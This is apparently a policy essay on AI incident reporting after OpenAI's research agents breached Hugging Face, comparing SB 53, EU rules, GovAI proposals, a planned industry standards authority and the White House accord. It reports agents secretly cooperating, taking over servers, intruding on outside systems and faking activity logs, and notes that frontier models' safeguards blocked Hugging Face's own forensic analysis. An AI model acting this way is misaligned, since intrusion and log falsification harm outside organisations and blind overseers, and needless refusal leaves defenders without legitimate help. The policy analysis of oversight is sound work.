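The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI does.

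The two companies worked out what had happened by sharing their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A server name is an ordinary threat indicator, and sharing this one would have revealed almost nothing about Hugging Face's business. If Hugging Face had found it early and sent it to an exchange that OpenAI also belonged to, OpenAI might have recognised its own machine several days sooner.

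OpenAI was much quicker to tell JFrog about the flaw in its software. By custom, security researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maker, who fixes it and credits them. Willison (2026) points out that JFrog's public release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. OpenAI's staff had no comparable custom for whom to warn about agents that were secretly cooperating, and the agents reached the internet through a different flaw two days later.

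### No sign of the Forum's channel

There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the Forum's channel. The exchange is confidential, so members may have received a warning that outsiders don't know about. But on 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly asking OpenAI for more details, which suggests that at least part of the industry was relying on the news.

The channel couldn't have warned Hugging Face, which isn't a member, but it might have helped the other five members. By 6 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a server in its research systems, and another developer could have searched its own records for something similar.

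Other developers had similar problems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their AI systems had got into outside organisations' systems without permission. In September, Reuters tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Agents from three of the Forum's six members had therefore intruded on outside systems. If any of the Anthropic or Meta incidents happened after early July, a warning from OpenAI might have prevented it.

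The earlier repeated-game model assumes that a firm knows about its own incidents, but OpenAI may not have knowingly withheld a warning. OpenAI's report says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how significant the agents' messages were. Fortune (2026) also concluded that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face went public. A penalty for silence cannot make a firm report an incident when nobody there realises they should.

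OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. For incidents like this one, an information-sharing club might gain more by requiring members to monitor their own agents than by punishing late reports.

This explanation depends largely on OpenAI's own account. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, review the agents' behaviour, but only from 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or responded, according to Mission Local. They therefore couldn't say whether anyone at the company had recognised the danger in May and kept quiet.

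### What California and the EU required

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's emergency services office within 15 days. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold".

The law's threshold is high. The law covers deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The agents did fake parts of their activity logs, so the deception clause arguably applied, but the state evidently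 did not read it that way.

Legislators narrowed the law before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The first change excludes most near misses.

A report to the state would have been little help to other developers anyway. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that California exempts these reports from public records requests and publishes only a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

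Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. When a company reports no incidents, the state can't easily tell whether it had none or hid one, and an information-sharing group of developers has the same problem.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. The earlier bill would have required annual outside audits, and an auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have asked about the activity in May. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

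The choice matters beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. Carnegie describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It wants California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, but the law's reporting rule produced none in its first big test.

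OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the incident. However, EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. EU officials may therefore know things about the incident that would help Anthropic or Meta, but OpenAI has no duty to tell either company.

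### GovAI's seven changes

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends seven changes to the reporting rules. The right-hand column shows how each one applies to the Hugging Face case.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | OpenAI might have had to report the events of May, June and early July |
| Cover incidents in training, testing and internal use | The rules would clearly have applied to an internal test of an unreleased model |
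| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI could not have limited the review to 18 days |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face might not have spent days without knowing whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Investigators would have had more reliable records |
| Try out a safe harbour for early, candid reports | OpenAI's lawyers would have had less reason to delay |
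| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and spread the lessons | Other developers would have received the findings as a matter of course |

The seventh change is the most relevant to competitors, because under the other six all the information could stop at the regulator.

The first change would need a shorter deadline than California's 15 days to prevent an attack like this. If OpenAI had reported the 27 June alarm 15 days later, the report would have arrived on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. A report on the server takeover would have arrived on 20 July. Only a report on the May activity would have reached the state in time, by about 10 June, and an official would still have had to recognize the activity's importance, which OpenAI's own managers had not done.

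### Would a legal duty make companies share less?

Mandatory reporting could add the penalty that the Forum's agreement appears to lack, because a company that hides a reportable incident from the state breaks the law. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the Hugging Face incident should end the belief that voluntary initiatives can replace government oversight.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that this would discourage voluntary sharing. How much it would do so depends on what triggers the duty. If the duty begins when a company discovers an incident, as in California, telling competitors adds no new duty, so a company that intends to obey the law has little to lose by telling them too.

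The warning is more convincing for borderline cases. Suppose an engineer tells other members that an agent's behaviour was "extremely serious", while the company's lawyers decide that it fell just short of the threshold. The engineer's message could later become evidence against the company. Next time the lawyers may ask to approve every message, or stop the messages altogether. A vague threshold makes such cases more common, so the Forum is right to ask for precise definitions.

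Experience in banking and aviation suggests that mandatory reporting and voluntary sharing can coexist. US banks must report suspicious customers to the Treasury, and they also share suspicions with each other. Airlines share safety data under a regulator that can punish them. Both have legal protection for what they share, which is why GovAI's safe harbour matters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and distinguishes reporting systems run by regulators from those run by other government agencies. AI developers might be more willing to report near misses to an agency that can't punish them, as pilots are when they report to NASA.

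The Forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. The Hugging Face case partly supports this. On 6 July OpenAI could have reported, in good faith but partly mistakenly, that it had found the problem and rebuilt the server. It restarted the tests the next day. Even a brief notice with those mistakes might have led another developer to check its own systems. A rule could require a short notice within a few days and a proper analysis later.

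California's penalty seems too small to change much. If a company sees a 10% chance that the state will discover a hidden incident, the expected cost of the maximum $1 million fine is $100,000. Admitting to a serious incident could easily cost a large developer more than that in lost customers alone.

A private club could set a larger penalty by contract. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Suppose a developer deposits $100 million and recovers $5 million a quarter. If the other members discovered after a year that it had hidden an incident, it would forfeit the remaining $80 million. At the same 10% chance of detection, hiding the incident would have an expected cost of $8 million. The club would still need a neutral judge to decide what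 counts as good faith.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could take on a role like this. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards organisation on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the attack. OpenAI publicly confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

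The companies first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies now intend to launch the standards authority without the government, and hope to do so by early 2027.

The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. According to a report on the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), the authority would also turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The working group was also discussing whether the authority should test models itself, which is now the job of the Commerce Department's AI centre.

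The companies have not said what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. It is also unclear who would receive the incident reports. If only the authority's staff received them, the authority could act as a trusted third party. If the three founders received them directly, it would be closer to a smaller version of the Forum.

| Body | Members | Power over a member | Status in early December 2026 |
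|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Not announced | Planned |
| White House accord | Six companies | No penalties | Signed in September |
| US government's AI-ISAC | Mainly operators of critical infrastructure, as first proposed | Probably little beyond control of access | Planned |
| Singapore's international reporting pilot | Not settled | Probably none without national laws behind it | Proposed |

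### Why brokers cannot leave FINRA

The companies took the idea for their authority from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. It can do this because the Securities Exchange Act generally requires a firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and for most firms FINRA is the only one available. A firm that FINRA expels can't lawfully carry on that business.

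Until 1983, a broker could choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, instead of joining FINRA's predecessor. Congress then made membership mandatory. The SEC still approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes.

An AI developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models. The authority would have FINRA's structure without the law that makes FINRA's members obey. Its founders might follow its rules anyway to protect their reputations, but the developers that most need outside discipline could choose not to join.

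SEC supervision also gives FINRA considerable protection from antitrust suits. Three AI developers that set rules for their rivals without a government supervisor would lack that protection, and subscribers are already suing all three over the proposed slowdown.

Congress could create the missing obligation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Two, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent organisations to check the models, so auditors certified by the Standards Authority might have a role under either.

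The third bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, presumably including attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Liability would give developers a much stronger reason to prevent such incidents, but it could also give them a reason to hide one, unless Congress protected companies that report promptly. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

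### The White House accord and Meta's objections

Meta preferred a looser arrangement, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later, on 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

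The one-page accord calls for four layers of safety controls at AI developers but sets no penalties or timetable. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of the reported terms requires companies to tell competitors about incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord's message as "police yourselves".

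Zuckerberg called the accord a start. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, has since asked for more, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor who can read a company's internal records might find unreported incidents, but this would help competitors only if the auditor could share them outside the company.

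Meta and Nvidia have commercial reasons to prefer an accord without a regulator. Meta would have to follow standards that three of its rivals had drafted, and developers would need fewer of Nvidia's chips if they slowed down. Their opposition could still be justified. A body that three leading developers control might well write rules that suit those three, and Bill Gates, among others, has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI.

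### Government and international exchanges

The US government's planned AI-ISAC would deal mainly with defence against attacks. The administration proposed it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to spread warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge. It could be suitable for sharing details such as which credentials were stolen and which server names were suspicious in the Hugging Face case. A developer would have less reason to send it a frank account of why its own agents misbehaved, especially if officials from other agencies could read it.

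An executive order of June 2026 also encourages developers to voluntarily share frontier models and related information with the government. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advises companies to keep careful control over anything they share, including confidential material. Such advice is normal, but it means a company's lawyers will probably review a voluntary report before officials see it.

Singapore's proposed pilot could include developers and governments outside the United States. The Forum has no Chinese members, and an American standards body seems unlikely to attract many. But Singapore can't compel a developer in California or Beijing to report, so the pilot would depend on volunteers or on laws in the developers' own countries. Starting with incidents that are already public may be easier, because governments could then agree on a common format before asking anyone for confidential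 information.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

These arrangements cover different sets of companies. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Forum looks at how a model performs compared with others in wide use. The accord's signatories include Nvidia, which isn't in the Forum, but not the Forum members Microsoft and Amazon.

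After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia launched another security alliance with 36 other technology companies, including Microsoft and SpaceX. The alliance does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. Those are the three companies planning the Standards Authority, and two of them have disclosed intrusions by their own agents. If each group keeps its findings to itself, a developer would have to join several to hear about every serious flaw.

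Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to worry about standards written by companies that mostly keep their best models closed. A rule might require developers to monitor every user or withdraw a dangerous model, and open developers can do neither once people have copies. If government agencies or insurers then dealt only with certified developers, the rule would become a barrier to entry.

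The Hugging Face attack showed why this could harm security. The company tried to analyse the intrusion with leading US models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open model running on its own machines.

An open model cannot be recalled once it is released. This is a real danger, and a standards body could reasonably demand more testing first. Who should hear about attacks is a separate question, because the Standards Authority could refuse to certify an open model and still send its developer, and a platform like Hugging Face, the warnings they need to protect themselves.
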